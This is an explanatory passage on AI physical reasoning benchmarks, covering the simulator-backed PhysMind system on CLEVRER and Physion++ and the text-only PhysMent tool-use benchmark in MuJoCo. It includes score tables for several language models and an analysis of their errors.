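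The system calculates motion with formulas rather than in small time steps. A block sliding at speed *v* on a surface with friction coefficient *μ* travels *v*²/(2*μg*) before it stops, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 metre per second with a coefficient of 0.1, this is 51 centimetres. If the system estimates the coefficient as 0.08, the simulated block slides 64 centimetres and may hit something that the real block never reaches.

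The researchers tested PhysMind on 4,280 CLEVRER questions about 1,000 videos. The table gives the percentage of questions answered fully correctly.

| | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 7.19 | 25.40 | 9.75 | 11.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 50.32 | 42.71 | 16.63 | 34.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with PhysMind | 76.97 | 66.96 | 70.58 | 72.55 |
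| GPT-5.5 alone | 77.21 | 85.71 | 51.33 | 67.24 |

In another experiment, on 100 of the videos, the researchers gave the language model the recovered path of every object but didn't let it run the simulation. Its score on predictive questions hardly changed (61.43%, compared with 60.00% for the full system), but its score on counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened without one of the objects, fell from 71.89% to 16.22%. That is about what Gemini 3 Flash scores from the video alone, so knowing the paths gave the model almost no help with these questions.

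PhysMind therefore passes the problem to a tool, as its mistakes confirm. The researchers traced 117 wrong answers to the earliest visible fault and found that 92% began while the system was building or fitting the scene. Without a simulator, GPT-5.5 did much better than PhysMind on predictive questions, so a strong model can sometimes forecast visible motion better than a reconstruction with small errors.

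The tool suits CLEVRER unusually well. Its formulas cover sliding, free flight and collisions between pairs of objects, and it can change a scene only by removing an object, which is the change used in CLEVRER's counterfactual questions. A question about doubling a cube's weight would be a harder test of whether the method generalises.

On Physion++, PhysMind scores 59.64%, compared with 51.56% for Gemini 3 Flash alone and 58.07% for GPT-5.5. Its lead over GPT-5.5 is six videos out of 384. The researchers also marked the two objects in question throughout the video to see whether the models had lost track of them. Gemini 3 Flash improved by less than three points, and the other three models tested did no better.

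### Letting the model run experiments

*PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) removes vision and has the model work entirely in text. The benchmark has 105 scenes in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and the model has 26 tools for actions such as pushing an object, letting time pass or reading a speed. One task is to find which sphere is hollow. A hollow sphere rolls down a slope more slowly than a solid one, so the model can set the spheres rolling and compare their speeds. Since the simulator computes all the motion, the model needs only to choose useful experiments and interpret the results.

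The researchers allowed 5, 10, 15 or 20 rounds of tool use and told each model its limit. The table gives the percentage of scenes solved by each of four models, out of seven in total.

| Model | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 15 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.5 | 50.4 | 51.4 | 66.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.4 | 37.1 | 46.7 | 56.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.4 | 49.5 | 48.6 | 50.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5 | 39.6 | 42.3 | 40.5 |

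Access to a correct simulator did not make these models reliable. They did worst on scenes that involve a single physical concept but need a chain of experiments, where most scored below 30%. In one such scene, the model had to find the angle at which an object starts to slide, but it submitted the slope's current angle after two of its five rounds, without testing any other. Models also let too little time pass or used the wrong values in a formula. The scores are somewhat too low, because the automatic marking rejected 150 answers that the researchers later judged correct, such as "2" where the answer key had "object_2".

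Chan and colleagues also measured what share of the numbers in a model's reasoning came from the simulator. DeepSeek R1 had the lowest share of the seven models, 51%, but it solved 48.5% of the scenes, close to the best average of 50.0%. It may have been answering partly from textbook knowledge, which works as long as the simulator follows ordinary physics. Weakening or tilting gravity without telling the model would test this, because a model relying on textbook knowledge would keep answering for ordinary gravity instead of the altered scene.
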